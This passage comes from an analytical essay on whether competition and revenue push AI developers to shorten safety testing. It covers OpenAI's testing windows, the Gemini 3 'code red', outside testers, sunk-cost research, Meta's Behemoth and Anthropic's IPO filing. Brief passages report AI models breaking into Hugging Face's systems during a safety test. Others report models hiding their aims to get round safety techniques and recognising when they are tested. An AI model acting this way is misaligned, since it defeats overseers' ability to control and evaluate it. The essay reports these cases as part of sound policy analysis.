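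Even if a court found that ChatGPT contributed to the death, that would not show that the single week of testing in May 2024 was to blame. Those tests were for catastrophic risks, so another month of them would not have examined how the model treats a distressed teenager over hundreds of messages. More red-teaming, which the family says staff asked for, might have done so if the testers had held long conversations.

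The family's best evidence is the safety report that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025, which they read as showing that the company had originally tested GPT-4o with one question at a time. GPT-4o scored 100% on those tests for handling requests for self-harm instructions, but 73.5% on conversations with several turns. The lower score comes from a set of test conversations, so it doesn't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. Also in August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

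If the family have read the report correctly, OpenAI could have run the single-question test for six months and still missed the problem. It also had months after the launch to find it, since Raine's conversations with ChatGPT began in September 2024, four months after GPT-4o came out, and he died seven months after that. The family also blame changes to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. They allege that five days before the launch, OpenAI stopped requiring ChatGPT to refuse all discussion of self-harm, and that it relaxed its rules again in February 2025. The May 2024 launch deadline might help to explain the first change, but not the second, made nine months later.

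The shortened test may have contributed to a death, but nobody has established that it did. The alleged failures in test design and in later decisions would be serious even if OpenAI had not hurried. Courts will have many chances to examine them. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs filed complaints against the company in a single week of October 2026.

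### From six months to a few days

After GPT-4o, OpenAI said it would allow more time for these tests. Nine months later, in April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testing periods had shrunk. Eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside said they now had days for work that used to take months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025). Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release, and it took them two months to discover some of its dangerous abilities. Some testers had less than a week with o3, a more capable model that OpenAI was about to release.

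| Model | Reported time | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | Six months | Testers' access before release |
| GPT-4o (2024) | One week | Tests for catastrophic risks |
| o3 (2025) | Less than a week | Access for some testers before release |

The figures cover different things, so they don't give a reliable rate of decline. OpenAI may have spent much longer testing o3 than some of its testers did. But it is still worrying that GPT-4's dangerous abilities took two months to find, because a tester with one week would have missed them unless methods had improved a great deal in the meantime.

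OpenAI said automation had made testing faster, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". To fit six months of work into one week, automation would have to make it about 26 times as fast. That is quite possible for some tests. A program can put thousands of prepared questions to a model overnight, and a danger that took two months to discover in GPT-4 could become a routine question for every later model. Automation helps much less with dangers that nobody has thought of yet, which are more likely in a model with new abilities. Longer access gives testers time to notice something odd and investigate it.

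The Financial Times' sources also objected to what OpenAI was testing. A determined attacker might retrain a model on specialised material, such as biology data, to bring out abilities that ordinary use doesn't reveal. OpenAI had committed to testing for this, which takes custom data and outside experts. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI had done so only with older, less capable models. OpenAI's safety report for o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3, gave a result for a retrained GPT-4o but none for newer models. OpenAI replied that no standard requires such retraining and that it documents its methods openly.

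Testers had sometimes worked on checkpoints, which are versions of a model that OpenAI saved during development. A former technical employee called this bad practice because the company could then release a model that nobody had tested. OpenAI said the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models. If so, testing them is a sensible way to start early, but outsiders can't check how similar the two were.

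A few days after the Financial Times story, an OpenAI spokesperson told the newsletter Obsolete that the company's safety practices "continue to be really rigorous" and that it wasn't very fair to describe its testing as reduced. The day before Obsolete published these comments, OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. A company may test a model properly without writing up the results, but outsiders then have little evidence that it did.

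The sources blamed competition for the shorter tests. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* quotes a tester of o3 who thought the hurry was "reckless" and attributed it to greater demand for the technology. Others named Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek as the rivals OpenAI wanted to stay ahead of. None of them linked a change in o3's release date to a particular release by a rival, so this is evidence of general pressure rather than of a response to one event.

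OpenAI has also been releasing models more often. It released GPT-5 in August 2025 and replaced it with GPT-5.1 about three months later, so a six-month test would have outlasted GPT-5's time as the company's top model. A model that is only a little more capable than the last may need less testing, but small gains in capability add up, and competition is one reason for the frequent releases. The Financial Times published its report before o3 came out, so its sources could only warn of possible harm.

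### The "code red" over Gemini 3, December 2025

Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025 to wide praise. On 1 December Altman declared a "code red". Fortune (2025), citing The Information, reported that he told staff this was a critical time for ChatGPT and that OpenAI would delay other projects, including advertising, to improve it. OpenAI had signed computing deals worth $1.4 trillion, and Keegan suggests in *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini* that Altman feared the company could not pay for them if ChatGPT lost popularity. OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2, on 11 December, less than a month after GPT-5.1.

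Before the launch, The Verge, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December but moved the release forward because of pressure from competitors. A copy of the article on TechYes gives 9 December as the new target. If the original date was in December, the launch came at most 20 days early.

OpenAI disputed this. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) quotes Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications business, as saying that the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular". OpenAI had been building the model for many months, and selected customers had been trying it for several weeks, so it existed before the code red. Simo also denied that the company had rushed the release (Axios, *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble*, 2025).

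Most of this is compatible with The Verge's report, because a company can work on a model for many months and still move the launch by two weeks at the end. The two accounts conflict only over why GPT-5.2 came out that week. The Verge relied on an unnamed source, but that source predicted the launch to within two days and so probably knew the schedule. Simo spoke under her own name, but she had an obvious interest in denying that a competitor had hurried her company. OpenAI probably brought the launch forward by between a few days and three weeks.

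Bellan (2025), in *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after ‘code red’ memo*, writes that some employees reportedly asked OpenAI to postpone the release so that it could improve the model. Their request was about quality, and Bellan mentions no unfinished safety test. Simo said the company releases models only when it is confident that staff have followed its safety protocols. On launch day, OpenAI faced a new lawsuit over a murder and suicide in Connecticut, but the deaths happened before GPT-5.2 was available.

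The evidence that a rival's release moved a specific launch date is strongest for GPT-5.2, but there is no evidence that GPT-5.2 lost any safety testing. OpenAI admits that testing of GPT-4o was squeezed, but only plaintiffs say that Google was the reason. Bard comes closest to being a case in which a rival's release led to both an earlier launch and less safety testing. Google relaxed its standards after ChatGPT came out and released a product that its own reviewers had judged unready.

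OpenAI still delayed some products despite the pressure to release them. At the GPT-5.2 launch, it postponed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT from December to early 2026 because it was still working on how to tell teenagers from adults, and it later delayed a far more capable model, GPT-6 Astra. A mistake with adult mode would have been easy for the public to understand and hard for OpenAI to excuse, particularly when it was already facing lawsuits over its treatment of vulnerable users.

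The term "code red" is also weaker evidence of panic than it sounds. OpenAI had declared several before to make staff drop less important work, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared 'Code Red' Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025). Altman later said that Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT less than he had feared, according to Windows Central's *Gemini 3 launch had less of an impact on ChatGPT*. Structural biologists similarly overestimated how much they would lose by coming second. OpenAI was also reacting to a better product, with no sign that Google had skipped a test to make it. In the race experiment, by contrast, players often answered a rival's unsafe move with one of their own.

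### Outside testers in 2026

Developers also let some independent organisations test a model before its release. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that several of these testers were struggling by July 2026. Some had days to study a model instead of weeks, as they had before. They often had to share a single connection to it, with a limit on how many requests they could send.

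Those two restrictions compound each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thorough test takes 100,000 requests and that four testers share a connection that allows 1,000 an hour. Each can send 250 an hour, so the test takes almost 17 days of continuous testing. A tester with five days could finish only 30% of it. Doubling the limit would help as much as doubling the time, without delaying the release.

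Testing has become more expensive too. Models do so well on many older tests that their scores are too similar to compare, and harder tests use more computing power. A client asked EquiStamp, a testing company run by Chris Canal, for a tougher version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to find serious software flaws that nobody had made public. Canal said that doing this responsibly would require buying information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million. One leading AI company told him not to worry, because its model could find new ones on the open internet.

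Testers have little power to ask for better terms because developers give them access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, attributed the short deadlines and limited access to this dependence, saying "You have to stay on their good side". A tester who complains publicly about access to one model may not get access to the next. Press reports may therefore understate the problem, and they are hard to check because the 
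people complaining tend to be anonymous. Outside testing is meant to stop a developer from shortening its own list of necessary tests, but it can't do that if the developer also chooses the testers and decides how long they get.

Some outside reviews have been less hurried. OpenAI describes one that lasted several weeks, in which assessors examined how the company had tested whether an attacker could retrain a model to make it dangerous. They recommended changes, and OpenAI adopted some of them. The assessors reviewed OpenAI's methods and results instead of repeating the tests. This saves time and money but leaves them relying on tests that the developer ran.

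Deadlines got shorter in 2026 while American companies were racing to release new models, and it is reasonable to suspect a connection. But the testers did not say which company had moved which date, or what its rivals had done just before. Even a developer with no competitors would face the rising cost of tests and models' growing ability to recognise when they are being tested.

Longer testing before release also carries a risk. During a safety test in July 2026, OpenAI's models, without human direction, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI has said it will review its rules for outside testing, including when testers may connect a model to the internet or lower its safeguards. Stricter rules should make such tests safer, but they take time to set up, which will leave less time for testing if the release date doesn't move.

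Some testers want to start while the developer is still training the model. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the important threshold, because a capable model with harmful aims could do damage during training or internal tests. Starting earlier would also move much of the work out of the last few weeks before a launch, when each day of delay costs the developer the most. But early tests examine an unfinished model, as OpenAI's checkpoint tests did, so somebody would still have to test the finished one before release.

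## What companies did with expensive models that disappointed

If the sunk-cost fallacy were strong enough, a developer would release any model that had cost enough, even one it had doubts about. Psychologists have run experiments on how people treat money they can't get back, and OpenAI and Meta have each had to decide what to do with a very expensive model that fell short.

### Experiments on money already spent

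*The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (Arkes and Blumer, 1985) describes the best-known experiment. Sixty people who had asked for a theatre season ticket at the normal price of $15 were randomly assigned to pay $15, $13 or $8. The tickets were all the same, so the price should not have affected how often people went. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 for those with the small discount and 3.29 for those with the large one. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly.

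This evidence is weak. Only 54 people remained after the researchers left out couples, and the differences are statistically significant only because the researchers tested for an effect in one direction. Oddly, a $7 discount had no more effect than a $2 one.

A questionnaire in the same paper comes closer to an AI company's position. Students imagined running an airline that had completed 90% of a $10 million project to build a plane invisible to radar, when a rival began selling a faster and more economical one. Of 48 students, 41 would spend the last $1 million to finish the plane, but only 10 of 60 would spend $1 million on such a plane if nothing had been spent yet. In another test, students who imagined the earlier spending put the plane's chance of financial success at 41%, compared with 34% for those who did not. If executives react the same way, past spending could make a weak model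 look better to them than it is.

However, the comparison is flawed because only the students who had already spent most of the money could get a $10 million plane for another $1 million. Those starting afresh could get a $1 million plane for $1 million or, in a follow-up, a $10 million plane for $10 million. Some of the students who carried on may simply have noticed that finishing was a bargain.

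In a 1976 study, Barry Staw tested how being to blame for a bad investment affects later spending. Business students played executives and chose which of a company's two product lines should get extra development money. They then learned how both lines had performed over five years and divided another $20 million between them. Students whose chosen line had done badly gave it more than students whose chosen line had done well gave theirs. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment, and a common explanation is that people want to prove their first decision right.

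Later attempts to repeat Staw's result have had little success. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave the same scenario to 365 Polish speakers, about 1.5 times as many participants as Staw had. Participants put more money into whichever line was doing well, and it made no difference whether they had made the first choice themselves. However, the study left out a step in which Staw asked the responsible students to justify their choice, which may have hardened their commitment. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a 2022 attempt as mixed. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support.

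Arkes and Blumer thought the sunk-cost effect came from a desire not to seem wasteful, and that explanation has held up a little better. *Revisiting the psychology of waste* tested 659 people in replications of three later studies by Arkes. It found the effect in two of them, though smaller than in the originals, and found no support for the third.

People seem to be less prone to the sunk-cost fallacy when they have spent real money. *Tuition fees and sunk-cost effects* (Ketel, Linde and colleagues, 2016) studied Dutch university students who signed up for extra tutorials costing up to €75. Each student drew an envelope that could take €10 off the price, cut it to €10 or make the course free. Across the whole group, students who paid more did not attend more. Paying more did raise attendance among the 45% who were classed as prone to the fallacy, based on their answers to a question about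 finishing a drink they disliked. The earlier version, *Tuition Fees as a Commitment Device* (2014), also reviews field experiments in other countries. Those with water purifier in Zambia and bed nets in Kenya found no significant effect. In Ecuador, children who got free school uniforms attended school less.

Białek and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same people showed the sunk-cost fallacy in imaginary scenarios but the opposite tendency in real choices. Some people clearly keep spending because of money they have already lost, but the effect is too unreliable to predict what a company's leaders will do with a disappointing model.

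### Good reasons to carry on

Many economists would add that continuing with a costly project is often sensible. Arkes and Blumer discuss an example from Northcraft and Wolf (1984), in which someone who has waited a long time for a bus may be right to keep waiting, because each minute makes it more likely that the bus is about to come. A developer that has trained a model for three months also knows how fast the model is improving and how much work is left. If finishing it would cost $20 million and bring in $50 million after running costs, the developer should do so.

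A company may also release a disappointing model to protect its reputation. If it cancels the model, investors may conclude that its methods have stopped working, and researchers may prefer to join a rival. If cancelling would make the next round of funding $200 million more expensive, a rational company would count that cost, because it lies in the future and depends on the decision. But a manager who approved the training run may protect their own reputation by releasing a poor model and delaying the admission of failure, even though the company loses by it.

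Outsiders cannot tell from a release alone why a company put out a disappointing model. The company may be unwilling to write off the money it spent, it may want to protect its standing with investors, or it may expect a modest profit. A cancellation is more informative because it shows that the company was willing to drop the model despite the money already spent.

### What a training run costs

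Epoch AI, a research group that tracks spending on AI, estimates that the final training run of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 used between 40,000 and 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. With 70,000 chips, 120 days and $2 an hour, the cost comes to about $400 million. The cost ranges from $130 million using the lowest of these estimates to $1.2 billion using the highest.

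The final training run produces the version a company releases. Before that run, the company pays for smaller experiments, computer-generated training data and models it never releases. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares these costs at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax.

| Developer | Period | Computing for research and development | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
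|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |

The totals for Z.ai and MiniMax come from documents they filed before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. OpenAI's total is less certain because it comes from documents the company showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year, and because Epoch AI had to guess how OpenAI spread some of its research costs over time. None of the figures includes salaries, which can be very large. Meta has spent billions of dollars staffing and equipping the AI unit it created in 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

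OpenAI's spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, but the cost of the final training run does not rise with every model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* suggests that OpenAI passed up a larger run for GPT-5 because it would have taken longer and the company was under strong market pressure. For 2026, OpenAI committed to about $50 billion of computing, roughly triple the year before, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. That sum covers answering customers' questions as well as training.

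These figures weaken the argument that training costs force a release. OpenAI's final training runs together used about a tenth of its research computing in 2024. If it had scrapped GPT-4.5, it would have lost the use of a $400 million run but kept what it had learned from billions of dollars of experiments. Developers also routinely write off the computing used to train models they never release.

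However, some of the other 90% may have been wasted. Epoch AI counted only the final training runs for models that OpenAI had released or announced, so it would have classed a large failed run as an experiment. An executive might also feel that the whole $5 billion had gone into the flagship model, which would make cancelling it seem ten times as wasteful.

A model's cost therefore depends on what one counts. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue that laws with cost thresholds should count the cost of discarded versions and of any model that helped train the final one. They point to DeepSeek-V3, which its Chinese developer, DeepSeek, reported cost less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, a more powerful model that the company had used to improve V3.

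### GPT-4.5: released, then withdrawn

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5 by the middle of 2024, according to The Decoder. In February 2025 Altman announced that GPT-4.5, which the company had called Orion internally, would come out first. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5's final training run probably ended in September 2024, about five months before the release. The dates suggest that OpenAI had once hoped Orion would be good enough to call GPT-5, though the company did not present it that way.

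OpenAI charged developers $75 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to GPT-4.5 and $150 per million tokens it generated, respectively 30 and 15 times the price of GPT-4o. In April 2025, OpenAI said it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its developer service in July. It explained that the new GPT-4.1 performed as well or better on many important tasks, responded faster and cost much less. Paying subscribers could still use GPT-4.5 in ChatGPT.

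OpenAI may have released GPT-4.5 because it did not want to waste the training run. But it also had ordinary reasons to release the model. The remaining work cost little compared with the training, some customers would pay the high price, and a new model shows investors that a company is making progress.

The withdrawal is harder to explain by the sunk-cost fallacy. OpenAI could have kept selling GPT-4.5 to developers to try to earn back more of the $400 million. Instead, it stopped after less than five months, when it had a cheaper model to offer them. Continuing to sell GPT-4.5 would also have used chips that could have served other customers.

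### Behemoth: announced, then abandoned

Meta had put itself in a more awkward position by praising its model publicly before finishing it. On 5 April 2025, it released two models, Scout and Maverick. *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), Meta's announcement, also described a much larger model, Behemoth, which was still in training. Behemoth had nearly two trillion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, and used 288 billion of them at a time. Meta said Behemoth beat GPT-4.5 and other leading models on several science and mathematics tests.

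Meta's engineers struggled to improve Behemoth substantially. *Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (Nusca, 2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company had postponed the release to June and then to the autumn or later. Meta had never publicly committed to a date. According to New York Times sources cited in BusinessGhana's *Meta built its AI reputation on openness*, Meta had finished training Behemoth by July, but the model had performed poorly in internal tests. Testing reportedly stopped when Meta set up a new AI unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs. A spokesperson said that in the past the company had not released everything it had developed.

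In August the New York Times reported that the new unit's leaders had abandoned Behemoth and were building another model from scratch, according to Slashdot's summary, *Mark Zuckerberg Plans To Shake Up Meta's AI Efforts, Again*. The report relied on unnamed sources, but later events support it. In January 2026, *The Llama 4 Herd*, a set of technical notes, still listed Behemoth as a preview, and Meta's next model belonged to a different family.

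Meta did not say what Behemoth cost, but the details it published allow a rough estimate. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per active parameter per token of text, or about 5 × 10²⁵ calculations for 288 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens. Meta reported that each chip performed 390 trillion calculations a second, so training would take about 37 million chip-hours and cost roughly $74 million at $2 an hour. The true figure could be much higher or lower, since Meta did not say how much of its text it used to train Behemoth, and the estimate omits the later stages of training. But Behemoth's main run probably cost much less than GPT-4.5's, and far less than Meta later spent on the people and equipment to replace it.

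Behemoth was also dropped by people who had not built it. Chris Cox, who had overseen Meta's AI division, lost that responsibility after the poor reception of Llama 4, according to Newsio's *From Llamas to Avocados* (2025). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, hired Alexandr Wang, the head of another company, to lead the new unit. *Vicarious Entrapment* cites several studies in which people were less likely to put more money into a failing project if they had not been responsible for starting it. Most such research uses students, but Dunegan, Barton and Duchon's *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions* found conditional support for the idea in a working organisation.

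The change of leaders may have made it easier to abandon Behemoth, but Zuckerberg had been in charge throughout and any change of strategy needed his approval. Meta also had less to lose than a company that depends on selling access to its models. It earns most of its money from advertising and had let people download earlier Llama models. Releasing Behemoth could even have done harm, because Llama 4 already had a bad reputation. The Decoder reports that Meta had submitted a specially tuned version of Llama 4 to a popular chatbot ranking instead of the one it released to the public.

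### Avocado, a delay into 2026

Meta's next large model, code-named Avocado, also had performance problems in training, and the company moved its planned launch from late 2025 to early 2026, according to Benzinga's *Meta Resets AI, Hardware Plans*, which cites CNBC. Peers's *Meta Tries to Light a Fire in AI Market* mentions a New York Times report of another postponement in March 2026. In April, Meta released Muse Spark, the new unit's first model. If this was Avocado under another name, as the timing suggests, Meta held back a costly model for several months even though it had released no leading model for a year.

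In Meta's own tests, Muse Spark roughly matched the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on many tasks but did not beat them overall. Meta's shares rose 6.5% on the news, on a day when the whole market was up strongly. The delay therefore seems to have been a sound commercial choice. After the embarrassment of Llama 4, another weak model might have hurt Meta more than waiting a few months did.

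These cases don't show how often past spending changes a company's decision about releasing a model. Outsiders rarely hear about models that companies drop before announcing them, and a model released only to justify its cost looks like any other launch. But Behemoth disproves the claim that a company must release every model it has spent heavily to train.

The OpenAI and Meta cases are much weaker evidence of how companies would handle safety concerns, because both companies were disappointed by what their models could do and neither had judged its model too dangerous to sell. Suppose two models each cost $500 million to train, and that after running costs one would earn $5 million a month and the other $200 million. A six-month delay would cost the developer $30 million for the weak model and $1.2 billion for the strong one. A company that readily shelves the weak model may still release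 the strong one before finishing its safety tests.

### Using an unreleased model to train others

A developer that shelves a large model can still get some value from it by using it to train a smaller one, a method called distillation. A language model learns by predicting the next word in a text. After "The cat sat on the", the text gives only one next word, such as "mat". The large model, called the teacher, gives probabilities for several words, perhaps 60% for "mat", 20% for "sofa" and 10% for "floor". The smaller model, called the student, learns to match both these probabilities and the original text, so it learns about several reasonable answers from each example.

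Meta trained Maverick in this way, with Behemoth as the teacher, and adjusted the balance between the two kinds of answer as training went on. Maverick uses 17 billion parameters at a time, about a seventeenth as many as Behemoth, which makes it much cheaper to run. Meta said that learning from Behemoth had substantially improved Maverick's quality but gave no figures. Fortune wrote that Llama 4 was "widely panned as a dud", so Meta may have recovered only a little of Behemoth's cost.

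A developer can usually use an expensive model to teach another model whether or not it sells the expensive one, so this use gives it little reason to release or withhold the model. It may still make shelving the model easier to accept, because the executives who approved the training run have something to show for it. Keeping the model private can also protect a developer's lead, because rivals can collect answers from a model that is on sale and train their own models on them. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's statement that MiniMax had gathered more than 13 million exchanges with Claude models for this purpose.

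Distillation is less reassuring when a developer has withheld the teacher because it is dangerous. The student may acquire some of the same dangerous abilities, so it needs its own tests before release. The company also still uses the teacher internally, where it poses risks even though customers can't buy it.

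## Anthropic's stock market listing and what it told investors about delay

OpenAI and Meta dropped weak models despite the money they had already spent on them. Expected revenue is more likely than past spending to make a company rush a release, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to describe its expected revenue in detail when it applied to sell shares to the public. It published its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, on 26 October 2026.

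American law makes a company liable for false or misleading statements in a prospectus, so the figures are more dependable than most of what developers publish about themselves. The warnings are harder to interpret, because a company has a legal reason to list every danger its lawyers can think of. Shareholders find it hard to sue over a risk that was disclosed before they bought.

Despite the warnings, Anthropic's offering raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, the most any company had raised in a first sale of shares, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The shares began trading on 19 November and opened at $111.50. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reported that they closed at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows. Combs (2026), in *Anthropic IPO is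 largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*, put the company's value at the listing at $1.5 trillion.

### What a month's delay could cost

In mid-October Anthropic gave a preliminary figure of $16.8 billion for its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*). It raised the figure to $16.956 billion in an amended filing on 2 November (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Quarterly revenue a year earlier was $1.382 billion.

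Anthropic also told investors that over 80% of its third-quarter revenue came from model versions it had released in the previous six months. On revenue of $16.8 billion, that is over $13.4 billion, or about $4.5 billion a month. The result is almost the same with the revised revenue figure.

The $4.5 billion is the most Anthropic could have lost in sales in a month without its recent models. It would have lost that much only if every customer of those models had stopped paying, and most would have gone on using an older Claude model. The figure also covers several models, so postponing one would have put only part of it at risk. And it is revenue, whereas m, the cost of waiting in the earlier inequality, is profit. The lost profit would have been smaller than the lost revenue, because Anthropic pays nothing to run a model that nobody is using.

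*Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026) reproduces July figures from Ramp, which issues credit cards to businesses. The figures show how Ramp's customers divided their spending among Anthropic's models, including how much still went to older ones.

| Model | Share of July spending | Newer version on sale by the end of July |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 28.0% | Opus 5 |
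| Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | Sonnet 5 |
| Opus 4.6 | 6.9% | Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.6% | None |
| Opus 5 | 3.5% | None |

Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July. If spending by Ramp's customers was even through the month, about 14% of it went to Opus 5 during the model's eight days on sale, which is fast adoption. But over the whole month, customers spent twice as much on Opus 4.6 as on Opus 5, although Anthropic had released three successors to Opus 4.6. If Opus 5 had come out in late August, many of its first customers would presumably have used Opus 4.8 for another month. Ramp's customers may not be typical, and more than a third of the spending isn't assigned to any model.

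New versions can also reduce what existing customers pay. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts on new models and negotiated discounts together took about $600 million off revenue between the second and third quarters.

Revenue growth gives a rougher but more realistic estimate of the cost of waiting. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion from the second quarter to the third. If the company had released nothing new and its revenue had stayed flat, it would have missed out on that $5.4 billion, or $1.8 billion a month. The loss might have been smaller, because businesses were still adopting the older models, or larger, because some customers would have left for a rival.

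Suppose running the models would have used up a third of the $1.8 billion (an invented share). Then m would be $1.2 billion, six times the figure in the earlier example. A developer that expects to pay for a tenth of any harm, and expects a month of testing to cut its probability by one percentage point, would wait only if the harm exceeded $1.2 trillion.

The monthly ceiling leaves out revenue that a delay would lose after the month was over. The Financial Times, which Willison quotes, reported that OpenAI's revenue had jumped 35% in the quarter to date, as the launch of GPT-5.6 in July revived a slow year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames Anthropic's slower third quarter partly on models that compared poorly with OpenAI's. A business that switches to a rival during a delay may not come back, and its spending might have grown a lot. Anthropic reported "net revenue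 retention" of about 900%, which means existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year before.

### Bills for computing

Anthropic reported about $265.6 billion of fixed computing commitments at 30 June 2026. Other published totals are more than three times as large, largely because Anthropic kept signing contracts. Its commitment to Google alone rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the two filings.

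The first filing left the total blank (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*), so readers added up the parts themselves. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) combines $417 billion of contracts that start in 2026 or 2027 with $125–150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031. It dates the $417 billion to the end of 2025, which is hard to reconcile with a total of $265.6 billion six months later. Mowshowitz arrived at roughly $800 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) counts only the minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which Anthropic owes whether or not it uses their computers.

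| Source of the figure | Total | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at 30 June | $265.6 billion | Fixed computing commitments on that date |
| Sean | $276.2 billion | Minimum payments to three suppliers, from the amended filing |
| Forlini | $542 billion to $567 billion | Contracts in the first filing, including capacity that starts as late as 2031 |
| Anthropic, amended filing | $895.4 billion | Purchases and leases signed up to 30 September and afterwards, nearly all for computing |

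Leases account for part of the gap between June and November. Around the end of September, Anthropic began signing agreements for data centres that partners will manage for it, with rent of $125.2 billion over five years. It also made deals worth up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX between May and October, some of them too late to be included in the June total.

Under the earlier algebra, these bills give Anthropic no reason to hurry as long as it can pay them, and in 2026 it could. Nolan puts its cash, short-term investments and available credit at $146.6 billion on 30 September. Even at the full $4.5 billion a month, a six-month delay would have cost $27 billion, less than a fifth of that. Anthropic could also have used some of the idle chips for research.

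Anthropic's finances could be tighter in a few years. The contracts total $895.4 billion, about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and last from one year to 20. Anthropic has in effect bet that its revenue will grow several times over, and it relies on new models for that growth. If revenue falls short, the need to pay these bills could push it to release models sooner. Anthropic already pays extra for computing at short notice. It spent $5.0 billion on short-term contracts in the third quarter and named them as a main reason for its $567 million operating loss.

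### Warnings in both directions

Anthropic warned investors that delaying or limiting its models for safety reasons could slow it down relative to rivals that accept no such limits. This is m, the cost that a cautious company faces. Anthropic also warned that a safety failure could drive customers away. A careless company faces this loss, which is part of s × H, the harm that the developer itself would pay for.

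Anthropic attached no amounts or probabilities to either warning, so investors could not tell which it considered more serious. Sales lost to a delay show up in the next quarterly results, while a safety failure may never happen, or may happen years later and be hard to trace to a missing test. Managers who have to explain each quarter's results could therefore easily give the delay too much weight.

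Several other warnings concern the company's ability to judge a danger or pay for the damage. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic telling investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also said that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. It said its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims, and that its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result". That problem gives a company good reason to develop better tests before its next release, but less reason to delay the release just to repeat old tests.

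In the amended filing, Anthropic added that it might "imminently" reach a threshold that its safety framework defines as dramatically faster progress because of AI. Rijo explains that reaching it would trigger extra safety rules. Investors bought the shares 17 days later. They may have been willing to accept delays for safety, or they may have expected the rules to cause none, and it is impossible to tell which from the share price.

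### What investors were hoping for

Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, says the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. He reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. He also tells potential investors to expect no dividends. They can therefore make money only if the share price rises, which depends heavily on growth.

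Revenue growth had already slowed, from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's expected value on prediction markets fell by about 4% in response to the preliminary figures, and he thinks traders had expected much of the bad news. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, that is a drop of $60 billion, about 13 times the most Anthropic could have lost in sales from a month without its recent models.

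Shareholders bear nearly all of the loss from such a fall. Anthropic's offering covered only about 5% of the company, so a price 4% lower would have reduced the proceeds by about $3.3 billion. But founders and employees own shares too, and a company that pays staff in shares has to give them more when the price drops.

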